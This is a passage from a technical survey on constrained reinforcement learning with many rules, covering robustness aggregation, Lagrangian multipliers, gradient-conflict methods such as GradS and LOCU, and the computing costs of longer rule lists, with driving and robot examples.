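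A developer might average only over the rules active in the current scene, but the dilution then varies with the number of active rules. Running a red light incurs the full penalty if no other rule applies, but only a sixth of it at a junction where six rules apply, so the penalty is smallest at the most complicated junctions.

The standard STL "and", which keeps only the worst margin, avoids dilution but hides progress on every other rule. Suppose that, after rescaling, a car violates its safe-gap rule by 1 and its speed limit by 0.8. If it stops speeding, the minimum is still −1, so the training signal doesn't change. Varnai and Dimarogonas (2020), in *On Robustness Metrics for Learning STL Tasks*, call this the *shadowing problem*. In a 1,000-step drive with ten "always" rules, the minimum selects one of 10,000 margins. *Optimization with Temporal and Logical Specifications via Generalized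 Mean-based Smooth Robustness Measures* (2024) points out that a gradient-based method using the minimum typically follows the slope of one measured quantity at one instant.

Smoother formulas respond to more of the rules, but they again dilute each rule's effect. Varnai and Dimarogonas prove this for any smooth formula that ignores the order of the rules and returns $\rho$ when every rule has margin $\rho$. If all $K$ margins are equal and rise by a small amount $\varepsilon$, the combined value must also rise by $\varepsilon$. The rules are interchangeable, so each contributes $\varepsilon/K$. With ten equal margins, improving one rule by $\varepsilon$ therefore raises the combined value by about $\varepsilon/10$. This is still better than using the minimum, which doesn't rise until all ten margins improve.

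One common smooth version, which *STLCG++* (2025) describes, replaces the minimum with

$$-\frac{1}{\tau}\log \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{-\tau \rho_k}.$$

A larger $\tau$ brings the result closer to the true minimum. If all $K$ rules have the same margin $\rho$, the formula gives $\rho - (\log K)/\tau$, so adding rules lowers the score even though the driving stays the same. With $\tau = 1$, ten rules that each hold with a margin of 1 score −1.3, which looks like a violation. With $\tau = 10$, they score 0.77. Developers often raise $\tau$ during training so that the approximation is more accurate towards the end.

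Other formulas average the violations. In a version that *Specification-Aware Sparse Differentiation* (2026) uses for comparison, satisfied rules count as zero whenever the car breaks at least one rule. A single violation of size 1 then scores −0.5 on a list of two rules and −0.1 on a list of ten. The negative sign still correctly indicates a violation, but the same violation counts for less on a longer list. The designers of this averaging measure accept that using only the worst margin can be useful in safety-critical control. *SparseMax-dSTL* (2026) proposes a compromise in which margins close to the worst one share the gradient and the rest get none. Two rules that the car breaks about equally badly would then both influence the update.

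A product of pass-or-fail scores is stricter still. The overall score in the NAVSIM driving benchmark multiplies four such scores (collisions, drivable area, direction and traffic lights) by an average of softer scores, so a single failure reduces the total to zero. If a policy passes each rule 90% of the time, independently of the others, it gets a non-zero score on 66% of drives with four rules and on 35% with ten. When Girgis and colleagues fine-tuned their planner on this product, its overall score in real test scenes fell from 0.651 to 0.612. When they used three separate constraints instead, the score rose to 0.774.

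Developers can also base the penalty on the largest violation instead of the sum. *Phase-Gated Constrained Reinforcement Learning for End-to-End Capture and Detumbling of Non-Cooperative Targets* (2026) rescales each violation to a common range and uses the largest to set the probability that the agent loses all future reward. Several simultaneous violations therefore can't add up to an overwhelming penalty, and developers can add constraints without retuning the others. However, the largest violation shadows smaller ones, which add no penalty while it lasts.

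### Searching for the weights

In 2022, Roy and colleagues measured how hard it is to find good penalty weights by trial and error. Their constraints were yes-or-no conditions on the behavior of video game characters, rather than traffic rules written in logic. An agent had to reach a goal in a small arena while meeting up to three requirements: look at a marker 90% of the time, stay out of lava 99% of the time, and avoid running out of energy 99% of the time. For each requirement, they tried seven weights, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward. For each combination of weights, they trained one agent for 3 million steps.

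With the marker requirement alone, all seven runs produced agents that met it, and many of these agents also did well on the task. When the lava requirement was added, only two of 49 runs produced an agent that met both requirements and did well on the task. One used weights of 0.1 and 2, and the other used 0.25 and 1. With all three requirements, none of the 343 runs succeeded.

At seven weights per rule, ten rules would take about 282 million runs. A developer would use a smarter search than a full grid, but the falling success rate would still be a problem. Part of that fall comes from the particular rules rather than their number. Looking at a marker hardly interferes with reaching a goal, but avoiding the lava does, because it lies in the way. If the lava requirement had come first, the search with a single requirement would probably have gone worse. The 343 failures also don't prove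 that the task was impossible, since Roy and colleagues later trained an agent that met these three requirements and two more, using longer training and weights that adjusted automatically.

A team can make the search smaller by keeping easy rules out of the reward. In *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning*, Huang, Mair and colleagues (2025) used the robustness of three German interstate rules, in a fixed order of priority, as the reward for a highway planner. The rules cover safe distance, passing slower traffic on the left, and no-overtaking signs. The researchers left out the speed limit because a conventional planner can discard trajectories that are too fast. They reserved learning for violations that begin beyond the planner's two-second horizon, such as being stuck beside a long truck when a no-overtaking sign comes up.

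### Letting training set the weights

*Residual-Controlled Multiplier Learning for Stochastic Constrained Decision-Making* (2026) notes that a fixed penalty weight usually can't enforce a statistical requirement such as a safety limit, so the weight has to adapt during training. The standard way to do this is the Lagrangian method, which gives each constraint its own multiplier $\lambda_k \ge 0$ and combines everything into one function:

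$$\mathcal{L}(\pi, \lambda) = J_R(\pi) - \sum_{k=1}^{K} \lambda_k \big(J_{C_k}(\pi) - d_k\big).$$

The method treats training as a game in which one player chooses the policy to maximize $\mathcal{L}$ and an opponent chooses the multipliers to minimize it. If the policy exceeds limit $k$, the opponent can lower $\mathcal{L}$ without bound by raising $\lambda_k$. If the policy stays within every limit, the opponent can do no better than set all multipliers to zero, which leaves $\mathcal{L}$ equal to $J_R(\pi)$. The policy with the highest worst-case $\mathcal{L}$ is therefore the one with the highest $J_R(\pi)$ among those that meet every limit.

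The slope of $\mathcal{L}$ with respect to $\lambda_k$ is $-(J_{C_k}(\pi) - d_k)$. A step downhill of size $\eta$, with negative values cut off at zero, gives the update

$$\lambda_k \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda_k + \eta\,(J_{C_k}(\pi) - d_k)\big).$$

Between these updates, any standard algorithm can train the policy on the reward $R - \sum_k \lambda_k C_k$. This is the same as the fixed-penalty method, except that the penalties change.

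For example, suppose the gap rule applies alone, with a limit of 0.1 and $\eta = 1$, and the policy switches to the best style immediately after each update. The multiplier starts at 0 and the policy drives in style A, which exceeds the limit by 0.9. After five updates the multiplier is 4.5, and the policy switches to C. Style C is 0.1 below the limit, so the multiplier falls by 0.1 per update until it drops below 4. Then the policy returns to A for one update, and the multiplier rises by 0.9.

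From then on, the policy uses style A in one update out of ten and style C in the rest. Its average progress is 6.4, the best possible under that limit. But whenever a team stops training, it gets a policy that either always follows too closely or never does. A neural network policy changes more gradually and can mix styles, but the multiplier can still swing back and forth.

*HASARD* (2025), a benchmark for agents that act on what they see, found such swings in practice. The plain multiplier update kept costs close to the limit, but it fluctuated too much to comply consistently and often earned the lowest reward. A version that also responds to the current excess and how fast it is changing met the limits consistently and usually outperformed the other methods.

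### When a multiplier never stops growing

The update works badly if no policy can satisfy all the constraints. For example, no policy can satisfy both the gap and impeding rules with limits of 0.1, because the close-following rate plus twice the impeding rate is always at least 1, and the limits allow only 0.3. As a result, $\lambda_{\text{gap}} + 2\lambda_{\text{impeding}}$ grows by at least $0.7\eta$ at every update, and the penalties eventually far exceed the reward.

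Roy and colleagues created the same problem deliberately. For 7.5 million steps they required an agent never to touch the ground, which was impossible, and then replaced this with a constraint it could meet. The multiplier kept growing while the constraint was impossible. The critic, the network that predicts future reward and costs, became increasingly inaccurate, and the agent's performance collapsed. A rule that can be obeyed can have the same effect if the agent takes a long time to discover how to obey it.

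Their remedy was to normalise the multipliers with a *softmax*, a formula that turns any set of numbers into positive weights that add up to 1:

$$\lambda_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{a_0} + \sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}, \qquad \lambda_0 = 1 - \sum_{k=1}^{K}\lambda_k.$$

Training now adjusts the numbers $z_k$. Here $\lambda_0$ is the weight on the main reward, and $a_0$ is a reference value for that reward. One constraint can still dominate, but the combined signal stays bounded. With this change, the agent got through the impossible phase without collapsing.

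However, several unmet constraints leave little weight for the task. If $a_0 = 0$ and every $z_k$ has risen to 3, the main reward gets 4.7% of the weight with one constraint and 1% with five. Each constraint counts about 20 times as much as the reward in both cases, so the normalisation doesn't change which policy is best. But progress on the task has only a tiny influence on each update.

### Five constraints, alone and together

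Roy and colleagues then trained agents with five constraints. They kept the marker, lava and energy requirements and added a speed limit and a limit on time spent off the ground. When trained with only one of these constraints, every agent learned to reach the goal and obey the constraint, although some constraints, such as avoiding lava, slowed learning much more than others. These single-constraint runs lasted 3 million steps.

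An agent trained for 10 million steps with all five constraints at once obeyed them but failed the task entirely. It settled into a trivial behaviour, as a driving policy could by staying parked, and almost any attempt to move towards the goal broke a constraint.

Adding a sixth constraint, which required the agent to reach its goal in 99% of episodes, solved the problem. The trivial behaviour now violated a constraint too, and the multiplier on success grew until the agent abandoned it. The agent broke some of the other rules for a while but eventually satisfied all of them while reaching the goal.

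Adding a sixth constraint can't raise the return of the best allowed policy, so the better policy must have been available with five constraints, and training failed to find it. In this experiment, at least, going from one constraint to five worsened the results by making the search harder. Roy and colleagues did not report runs with two, three or four of these constraints using multipliers, so it is unclear at how many constraints the problem began or whether one particular pair caused it.

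Success alone is a sparse signal, because an agent that never reaches the goal gets no feedback on whether it is getting closer. Roy and colleagues therefore also applied the success multiplier to the main reward, which gives small amounts of credit for approaching the goal. They set the reward's weight to the larger of $\lambda_0$ and the success multiplier. This *bootstrap constraint*, as they call it, made learning much faster. It also worked with a different training algorithm, and in a much larger game world with four behavioural constraints, where training took up to 50 million steps.

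The developer also chooses the success threshold. A strict threshold makes reaching the goal a high priority throughout training, while a loose one mainly helps the agent escape its initial behaviour. In the larger game world, Roy and colleagues required the agent to succeed in only 80% of episodes.

### One budget or several

A single multiplier is enough if all rules share one budget, but then violations of one rule can use up the allowance for another. Suppose a team would allow a car to touch lane lines at 3% of steps and run red lights at 0.1%, and pools these into a budget of 3.1%. A car that touches lines at only 2% of steps could then run red lights at 1.1%, eleven times the intended limit. If running red lights pushes the total over budget, training can bring it back within budget by reducing line touching alone.

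The pooled total also hides changes in rare violations. If red-light running doubles from 0.1% to 0.2%, the total rises by only about 3% of its value. The team could count each red-light violation thirty times, but it would then again be choosing penalty weights by hand.

Separate budgets avoid this trade. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) describes a version for learning from recorded data where the policy receives a list of budgets, one for each kind of cost. An action counts as safe only if it is safe for every cost, so spare room in one budget can't offset a violation of another.

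But separate budgets need a reliable estimate of each rule's violation rate. Roy and colleagues updated the multipliers in their arena using the latest 2,000 steps, so a limit of 1% corresponds to 20 violations. A limit of 0.1% would correspond to two, and a policy exactly at that limit would often show none or four by chance, so its multiplier would move largely at random. Roy and colleagues also trained a separate critic for each cost so that a changing multiplier would not alter what the critics had to predict.

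The theory's assumptions can also become harder to satisfy as rules are added. *Lagrangian or Lyapunov?* (2026) analyses updates with one multiplier per constraint and assumes Slater's condition, which requires a solution that stays below every limit by at least $\delta$. Adding a rule can reduce the largest possible $\delta$ but can't increase it.

Even one multiplier per rule can be too coarse, because a single number has to average over different situations. *BEE* (2026) trains robots with human corrections and lets the multiplier vary with the situation. The multiplier stayed near zero where the policy already agreed with the correction and became large where the constraint was active. For driving, such a multiplier could be high for the safe-gap rule in dense traffic and low on an open road, but the algorithm would have to learn a function for each rule instead of a single number.

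Very long lists cause a more basic problem, because most of these methods have to go through every constraint. A single traffic rule, for example, can produce a copy for each nearby car. *Intersectional Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Large State and Constraint Spaces* (2025) proposes algorithms that can handle extremely large sets of constraints because they only need a way to optimise over the set, for example by finding the constraint that the policy violates most.

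### Recent tests with several multipliers

In the driving experiment by Girgis and colleagues, the planner stayed on the drivable area in 92.8% of real test scenes when fine-tuned with normalised multipliers, and in 66.1% when fine-tuned with equal weights. The figure was 78.9% before fine-tuning, so equal weights made the planner worse at staying on the drivable area. Girgis and colleagues also tried weights based on the planner's known weaknesses, with 80% of the total on the drivable area, but this reached only 76.5%.

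The multipliers also changed during training. Within about 1,000 steps, the planner's drivable-area compliance improved while its progress score fell. At around 2,500 steps, drivable-area compliance was satisfactory but collision avoidance had worsened, and the collision multiplier rose sharply, an adjustment that is impossible with fixed weights.

The way the algorithm rescales the signals also affected the results. The algorithm compares a group of attempts at the same scene and divides the differences in score by their spread. If it first adds the weighted reward and costs together, each rule's effective weight depends on how much its cost varies within the group. A yes-or-no violation has a spread of 0.46 if it occurs in 30% of attempts but only 0.10 if it occurs in 1%, so with equal multipliers the common violation has more than four times the influence. Changing one multiplier also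 changes the overall spread and therefore the effective weight of every other rule. Girgis and colleagues avoided this by rescaling each signal separately before adding them. With the same three limits but the usual method of adding first, drivable-area compliance reached only 88.7%.

Ishihara, Takasugi and colleagues (2025), in *Constraints as Rewards*, removed the reward and wrote the whole task as constraints. Their robot, which has six telescopic legs with wheels, had to stand up from arbitrary starting poses. It had five constraints: reach the target pose, don't fall, don't hit the floor with the body, don't swing a leg faster than 2 radians per second, and finish level. The pose constraint alone consisted of 12 separate limits, one for each joint angle and leg extension. Five hand-made reward functions failed to get the robot upright, but the constraints succeeded, even with only those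 on pose and falling.

They also added the constraints one at a time and averaged ten runs for each version. The pose score is 1 for a perfect final pose.

| Constraints in training | Pose score | Body contact (%) | Top joint speed (rad/s) | Final roll (°) | Final pitch (°) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pose, falling | 0.925 | 0.5 | 3.04 | 3.90 | 5.67 |
| + body contact | 0.920 | 0.1 | 8.94 | 6.93 | 3.78 |
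| + leg swing | 0.901 | 1.0 | 1.14 | 3.84 | 4.70 |
| + level finish | 0.896 | 0.6 | 1.67 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

Each new constraint improved the measure it targeted, and all three together reduced the pose score by about 3%. But when the team added the contact constraint, the legs swung almost three times as fast, and no constraint yet prevented this. When the team added the swing constraint, body contact rose to 1%, higher than before the contact constraint was added. With only ten runs per row, the small differences in contact may be due to chance. The team added the constraints in one fixed order, so the table can't show what each would have done alone.

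Each multiplier depended on how hard its constraint was to meet. The multiplier for falling settled early because the robot soon learned to stay up. Those for pose, contact and leg swing kept rising, while the one for finishing level rose and then fell once the robot learned to do so. The final policy worked on the real robot from all 19 starting poses tested. Ishihara and colleagues note that the approach suits tasks with a clear standard for "good enough" and may be hard to apply when the aim is to maximise something, such as walking speed. Training a driving policy this way would not reward progress beyond the required minimum.

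The number of constraints alone doesn't determine whether multipliers work. In *LOCU*, Lim and Yoo (2026) trained simulated robots to follow a circle while staying within a boundary and below a speed limit. Even with only these two constraints, policies trained with adaptive multipliers and PPO, a standard algorithm, failed to follow the circle reliably. Girgis and colleagues had used PPO with plain multipliers and three constraints to train a driving planner, which avoided at-fault collisions in 98.6% of real test scenes.

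Lim and Yoo also trained a two-legged robot with three constraints on balance, body height and foot timing. A rival method, which recalculates the weights at each update, met all three limits and had one of the two best returns. They then gave the robot a goal to reach and three more constraints, on speed, energy and contact with hazards. With the rival method, body tilt and height exceeded their limits by a factor of about 30. The method put large weights on constraints where they had little effect and almost no weight on those that most needed correction. Lim and Yoo attribute this failure to the weight calculation, which became numerically unstable when the constraints' effects on the policy differed greatly in size. Because the task also changed, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of going from three constraints to six.

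## When the updates for different rules interfere

Training can fail to find a policy that obeys every rule even if one exists. A training algorithm repeatedly estimates from recent drives which small change would improve the current policy and makes that change, without comparing all possible policies. With several rules, a change that reduces one kind of violation may increase another.

A neural network policy has thousands or millions of adjustable numbers, and the *gradient* of the return is the direction of change in those numbers that raises the return fastest. Each rule's cost also has a gradient, and the correction for that rule moves the numbers in the opposite direction to lower the cost. A Lagrangian update adds the gradient of the return to the corrections for all the rules, with each correction scaled by its rule's multiplier.

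### Corrections that add up or cancel

Suppose a policy has two adjustable numbers, its speed and its readiness to change lanes, so each update is an arrow in a plane. The gradient of the return is (1, 0), and following it makes the policy drive faster.

A collision rule and a safe-gap rule can both lower a car's speed. In one example, their corrections, with multipliers included, are (−0.6, −0.1) and (−0.6, 0.1). With the gap rule alone, the total update is (0.4, 0.1) and the car speeds up a little. With both rules, it is (−0.2, 0) and the car slows down. If a speed correction of −0.6 was enough for either rule alone, applying both corrects for the same concern twice and makes the policy too cautious.

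The multipliers can correct this later, because they fall once the costs are below their limits. But near-copies of a rule also make the combined penalty more likely to overshoot. If a team includes the same rule ten times, all ten multipliers move together, so their sum changes ten times as fast as a single multiplier would.

Suppose the car is stuck behind a slow lorry, following it too closely and holding up traffic. The correction for the gap rule is (−1, 0.2) and the correction for the impeding rule is (1, 0.2), so they add up to (0, 0.4). The sum still points towards changing lane, which helps with both rules, but the policy learns this slowly because the sum is less than half as long as either correction (about 1.02). If the policy has never tried to overtake, its recent drives contain no evidence that overtaking helps. The corrections are then (−1, 0) and (1, 0), which cancel completely,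 so training doesn't move the policy towards overtaking even though that would satisfy both rules.

For any number of rules, Lim and Yoo give the length of the combined correction:

$$\Big\|\sum_{k} \lambda_k g_k\Big\|^2 = \sum_k \lambda_k^2\,\|g_k\|^2 + 2\sum_{i<j}\lambda_i\lambda_j\,\langle g_i, g_j\rangle.$$

Here $g_k$ is the gradient for rule $k$. The last term is positive for a pair of gradients that point in similar directions, negative for a pair that oppose each other, and zero for a perpendicular pair. The number of pairs grows from three with three rules to 45 with ten.

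The formula also limits how much a long list of rules can conflict. Suppose all the weighted gradients have length 1. The inner product of any two is their *cosine similarity*, which is 1 for the same direction and −1 for opposite directions. Because the squared length of the gradients' sum can't be negative, the average similarity over all pairs is at least $-1/(K-1)$. Two rules can oppose each other completely, but the average among ten rules can't go below about −0.11. The average can be as high as 1 for any number of rules, since all the gradients can point the same way.

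The updates for many rules can still outweigh the update for one. If slowing down reduces violations of nine rules but increases violations of a minimum-speed rule, ten equal corrections produce a net push towards slowing down that is eight times the size of a single correction. The multiplier on the minimum-speed rule must then grow to about nine times each of the others just to cancel their combined effect.

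### Why a fixed weight can fail

The return can conflict with the rules in the same way. Hao, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees*, work out when a weighted average of two conflicting gradients still improves both objectives. Suppose the gradient for the return is (1, 0) and the gradient for lower risk is (−0.8, 0.6). If the return has weight $w$ and risk has weight $1-w$, the update improves both only if $w$ is between 0.44 and 0.56. If the risk gradient becomes three times as long, the range moves to between 0.71 and 0.79. Gradients change length and direction throughout training, so a weight that works early on can later make either the return or the risk worse.

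Their method instead removes from each arrow the part that opposes the other. In the example, this leaves (0.36, 0.48) and (0, 0.6). Their average, (0.18, 0.54), raises the return and lowers the risk. Hao and colleagues prove that every such update improves both, provided the gradients are exact and the steps are small enough. If the two arrows are almost opposite, the subtraction leaves almost nothing, and the method follows the risk arrow alone.

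In a simulated task where a car-like robot had to reach goals, the method had an episode violation rate of 0.48%, compared with 48.47% for PPO with multipliers, and a slightly higher return. In an emergency-braking test, it stopped safely from all 15 starting states, and its cost averaged 1.05% above the lowest possible.

However, the method merges all the rules into one risk signal before it computes any gradient, so it can't detect a conflict between two rules. The merging formula also gives each violation less weight as the number of rules grows. When the formula's sensitivity parameter is 1, a single violation of size 1 contributes 0.62 to the risk signal if there is one rule, but 0.15 if there are ten.

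### GradS: one rule per update

An early method for conflicts between rules was GradS, short for gradient shaping, which Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Gradient Shaping for Multi-Constraint Safe Reinforcement Learning*, designed as an addition to Lagrangian algorithms. It compares each pair of constraint gradients by their cosine similarity:

- Two constraints are *σ-conflicting* if the similarity is −σ or lower.
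- Two constraints are *κ-redundant* if the similarity is κ or higher.

These definitions depend on the current policy. A redundant gradient differs from a redundant rule, which is one that the other rules already imply. In a driving example from the paper, the lane-keeping and collision constraints are redundant for the current policy because the same change improves both, but neither constraint implies the other. In the same scene, lane keeping conflicts with a minimum-speed constraint. A different policy in that scene could reverse both relationships.

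At each update, GradS goes through four steps:

1. It shuffles the constraints and puts the first one on a shortlist.
2. It goes through the rest in order and adds a constraint only if its gradient is neither redundant nor conflicting with any gradient already on the shortlist.
3. It picks one gradient from the shortlist at random.
4. It multiplies that gradient by the length of the shortlist divided by the total number of constraints, and uses the result as the only safety correction in that update.

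With ten constraints and a shortlist of four, the chosen gradient is scaled to 40% of its strength. If all ten gradients are nearly identical, the shortlist has one entry, which is scaled to 10%, whereas a plain sum would add nearly the same gradient ten times. The multipliers can grow to compensate for the weaker correction, and because of the shuffling, a constraint left out of one update can be included in the next.

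Yao and colleagues attribute the trouble with redundant and conflicting constraints to learning by trial and error, where an overcautious or stuck policy stops collecting useful experience, rather than to the constraints themselves. In principle, they say, simply averaging the gradients should lead to the best policy. Random selection keeps opposed corrections from leaving the policy stuck, but the convergence guarantee becomes weaker as GradS leaves out more constraints per update.

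The tests of GradS used simulated robots that earn reward for following a circle. One version of the task had two constraints, on crossing a boundary and on driving too fast, and another added a minimum speed. The table shows the results for a car trained with PPO. "Worst cost" is the highest cost as a multiple of its limit, so anything above 1 is a violation.

| Safety correction | Reward, two constraints | Worst cost | Reward, three constraints | Worst cost |
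|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of all gradients | 137 | 0.61 | 18 | 3.13 |
| One at random | 233 | 1.85 | 211 | 1.85 |
| Most violated only | 166 | 0.81 | −7 | 5.99 |
| GradS | 221 | 1.04 | 199 | 0.62 |

With the plain sum, adding the third constraint, a minimum speed, cut the reward to only 18. A car that earns so little is hardly following the circle, so it was probably breaking the minimum-speed constraint. With GradS, the reward fell by only 10% and the car met all three limits. Averaged over four learning algorithms, the car with three constraints earned 22 with the plain sum and 197 with GradS.

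The third constraint didn't lower the reward for every robot. With PPO and the plain sum, a drone's reward rose from 138 to 257, while its worst cost rose from 0.80 to 1.54. A minimum speed may get a drone moving when it would otherwise stay still, much as the success constraint did for Roy and colleagues' agent. The reported results aren't enough to confirm this, because the two versions of the task may also differ in other settings.

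Choosing one constraint at random favors topics that many constraints cover, which matters for long rule lists. If eight of ten constraints are about speed, then on average eight of ten updates will be about speed, leaving two for the other constraints. A team that splits one traffic rule into several formulas would give that rule more influence. GradS reduces this effect by dropping near-copies before choosing. When Yao and colleagues added more constraints with similar speed and boundary thresholds, GradS performed consistently, while the plain sum failed to learn safe policies.

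Lim and Yoo had less success with GradS. It removes conflicts between gradients but doesn't stop the multipliers from swinging, and PPO still failed on their two-constraint circle task after they added it. When they varied the settings that control how fast the multipliers respond, only a narrow range gave fairly stable results.

### LOCU: all the rules in one step

LOCU, the method that Lim and Yoo propose, doesn't use multipliers that carry over from one update to the next. At each update it looks for the best small step that respects all the limits. If $\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable numbers, the problem is

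$$\max_{\Delta\theta}\; g_r^\top \Delta\theta \quad \text{subject to} \quad g_{c_k}^\top \Delta\theta \le d_k - J_{C_k}(\pi) \;\;\text{for } k = 1, \dots, K, \quad \tfrac{1}{2}\|\Delta\theta\|_F^2 \le \delta.$$

The first expression is the estimated gain in return. Each of the $K$ constraints limits the estimated rise in a rule's cost to the remaining slack. The last condition defines the *trust region*, which limits how far the policy can change in one update. It measures change in the policy's action probabilities rather than in the network's parameters, because a small change in some parameters can alter the driving a lot.

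Lim and Yoo prove that the best step is always a combination of $K+1$ directions, one for the return and one for each rule. With ten rules, the algorithm therefore has to search only 11 dimensions, however large the network is, and it then reduces the problem further.

The trust region has radius $R = \sqrt{2\delta}$, so an allowed step can raise rule $k$'s estimated cost by at most $\nu_k R$, where $\nu_k$ is the length of the rule's gradient. LOCU ignores the rule for this update if its slack, the limit minus the current cost, is at least that large. With $\delta = 0.001$, the radius is about 0.045. A rule with a gradient of length 1, a limit of 0.10 and a current cost of 0.02 has slack of 0.08, so it can't restrict the step. LOCU also drops rules whose gradients are close to zero, because dividing by such small numbers makes the calculation unstable.

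LOCU groups rules whose gradients point in nearly the same or nearly opposite directions. In each group, the rule with the least slack relative to its gradient helps define the search directions, while the other rules stay in the problem with their own limits. GradS instead ignores a redundant constraint entirely for the current update.

The remaining directions may still overlap, so LOCU replaces them with perpendicular ones. It uses Löwdin orthogonalization, a construction from quantum chemistry that treats all the directions alike. The more familiar Gram–Schmidt method processes them one at a time and passes errors on to later ones. In a test with noisy observations, Gram–Schmidt did better than Löwdin when the loosest constraints came last, but worse when the order was random or reversed.

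If the policy already violates some rules, LOCU makes a recovery update, which doesn't pursue the return. It finds the shortest weighted average of the violated rules' corrections. For the car behind the lorry, the shortest average of (−1, 0.2) and (1, 0.2) is (0, 0.2), halfway between them. Moving in that direction reduces both violations. LOCU then takes the longest step in that direction that the trust region and the satisfied rules allow, so the partial cancellation no longer slows learning. If the two corrections are exactly opposite, the shortest average is zero and the policy doesn't move.

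All of this relies on linear estimates that are accurate only near the current policy, so a step that meets every estimated limit can still slightly exceed a real one. Lim and Yoo also have no proof that repeated steps lead to the best policy overall.

### What happened with more constraints

In the circle task with two constraints, LOCU met both limits for the ball, car and drone. Of the methods that met both limits, it had the highest return for the ball and the drone.

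Lim and Yoo then gave the ball three constraints and added near-copies of them to make six and then nine. LOCU still met all the limits, but its return fell by about 21%. The rival methods' return fell by 13% to 32%, and they violated the limits frequently. However, the near-copies also narrowed the range of allowed speeds from 60–100% of the maximum to 70–90%. Since the reward depends on speed, at least some of the lost return comes from the tighter limits rather than the number of constraints.

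A later test avoids this problem. It used the task in which a two-legged robot walks to goals under six constraints. Lim and Yoo added two looser copies of each constraint. For example, the limit on body tilt was 15 degrees, and the copies used 20 and 25 degrees. Any policy that met the original six limits also met the other 12, so the set of allowed policies stayed the same.

With 18 constraints, LOCU earned about the same return as with six and met all the limits by the end of training. During the first fifth of training, an average of 9.5 constraints remained active after screening, and grouping reduced these to 5.7 directions. By the end, the averages had fallen to 4.9 active constraints and 2.8 directions.

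This tests the optimiser, because none of the 12 extra constraints forbade behaviour that the existing ones allowed, as a new traffic rule can. The result still shows that a longer list of constraints needn't in itself disrupt training. That is useful for driving, where a single rule can produce a nearly identical constraint for every car in range.

Screening and grouping contributed to this stability. When Lim and Yoo removed them along with the perpendicular directions, some runs ended with less than half of LOCU's return. Lim and Yoo also gave the six-constraint problem to a modern general-purpose solver without LOCU's perpendicular directions. The solver reported inaccurate answers in just 2 of about 24,900 updates, but recovery improved only partly because the equations themselves were too sensitive to small errors.

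### How many rules two controls can satisfy

A neural network has enough parameters to respond differently in thousands of situations, but a car has only two main controls at any one moment, steering and acceleration. Magliano, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe a geometric limit of this kind in *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Their method is a filter that alters a robot's actions near the edge of the safe region, and it assumes that the controls can cancel any drift across the edge. A constraint is active when the robot is exactly at its limit. In many practical cases, they say, the assumption means that the number of constraints active at once cannot exceed the number of independent controls.

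A car has two controls, acceleration and steering. If it is at the minimum safe gap and also at the edge of its lane, acceleration can hold the gap and steering can hold the lane position. If it is also exactly at the speed limit, the two controls must meet three conditions. Holding the gap might require braking at 2 m/s², while holding the speed requires zero acceleration.

The car can still obey all three rules, because braking at 2 m/s² also keeps it below the speed limit. Traffic rules usually require the car to stay on one side of a limit, not exactly at it. The two-rule maximum therefore restricts this kind of filter more than it restricts driving. Even two rules can conflict, though. If keeping a safe gap requires braking and a minimum-speed rule forbids it, the car can't obey both by steering within its lane.

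Helly's theorem, a standard result in geometry, gives a more useful limit. Suppose each rule allows a *convex* set of control settings, meaning that if it allows two settings, it also allows every setting between them. If no combination of steering and acceleration satisfies ten such rules, counting the car's physical limits as one of them, then some group of at most three rules conflicts. Engineers could therefore look for momentary conflicts by checking small groups, although ten rules make 120 groups of three. The theorem doesn't apply when the allowed settings aren't convex, as when a car can pass an obstacle on the left or the right but can't steer between the two.

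The number of controls restricts how many rules can be at their limits in one scene, but the full list of rules can be longer. A rule about traffic lights and a rule about motorway merging never affect the brake at the same moment. Their updates may still interfere in training because both change the same network.

Magliano and colleagues also found a way to make several constraints less restrictive. The original filter weakened any movement near a limit, including movement away from it, so a robot surrounded by constraints could hardly escape. The new version switches off the constraint for any limit that an action would move the robot away from. In simulated air hockey and drone tasks, robots with this change learned faster, and violations stayed close to zero.

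### The computing cost of another constraint

Each extra constraint also takes computing time. LOCU has to calculate a gradient for every rule, and in one implementation its training time rose from 17 minutes with two constraints to 25 minutes with nine. When Lim and Yoo processed the constraints in parallel, going from six to 15 added only 25 seconds to a run of about ten minutes.

Computation can grow faster for policies that treat driving as a sequence, as a language model treats text. *CORMA* (Ni, You and colleagues, 2026) studies policies of this kind that learn from recorded data. At each step, the policy receives the current state, the return it should still collect and the remaining budget for each constraint, then predicts an action. Each step therefore has four entries with one constraint, six with three and 13 with ten. A Transformer, the standard network for sequences, compares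 every entry with every other one, so this part of the computation grows with the square of the sequence length. Going from one constraint to ten makes it about 10.6 times as large. CORMA uses a different network, called Mamba, whose computation grows in proportion to the length, here by a factor of 3.25. CORMA took 5 milliseconds per decision, compared with 8 for the Transformer policy.

Ni and colleagues also compared 14 methods on circle tasks with two and three constraints, where the third was again a minimum speed. For the ball, seven methods met every limit with two constraints, but only CORMA did with three. For the car, the number fell from seven to four, and reward fell for 13 of the 14 methods. Some drop in compliance is expected simply because there are more limits to meet.

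CORMA can also adapt to new combinations of limits without retraining. This matters more as rules are added, because with five possible limits per rule, three rules have 125 combinations and ten have almost 10 million. For each constraint, CORMA trains a separate small network, or *expert*, to estimate the return achievable within that constraint's remaining budget. Another network weights these estimates and combines them into one target. In a drone task with three constraints, CORMA stayed within all three limits for combinations it hadn't seen in training, while the other methods' violations grew as the limits moved further from those used in training.

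The combined target is centred on a weighted average of the experts' estimates, which can be too high. In the earlier example with three routes, the car can earn 10 under the school-zone rule alone and 10 under the noise rule alone, but only 5 under both. Any weighted average of 10 and 10 is 10, so the target would be centred on a return that no compliant policy can reach. The network that chooses the actions also receives both budgets and might correct for this.

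## How temporal rules enlarge the learning problem

A temporal rule can add new situations for the policy to learn, because the right action may depend on what the car did earlier. Near-copies of an existing rule make the list of constraints longer but give the policy nothing new to learn.

Suppose two cars are rolling forward at walking pace, each two metres short of a stop line. One stopped a moment ago to check for traffic and is now setting off. The other hasn't stopped. The first may enter the junction, but the second must brake. A policy that receives only position and speed has to treat them alike.

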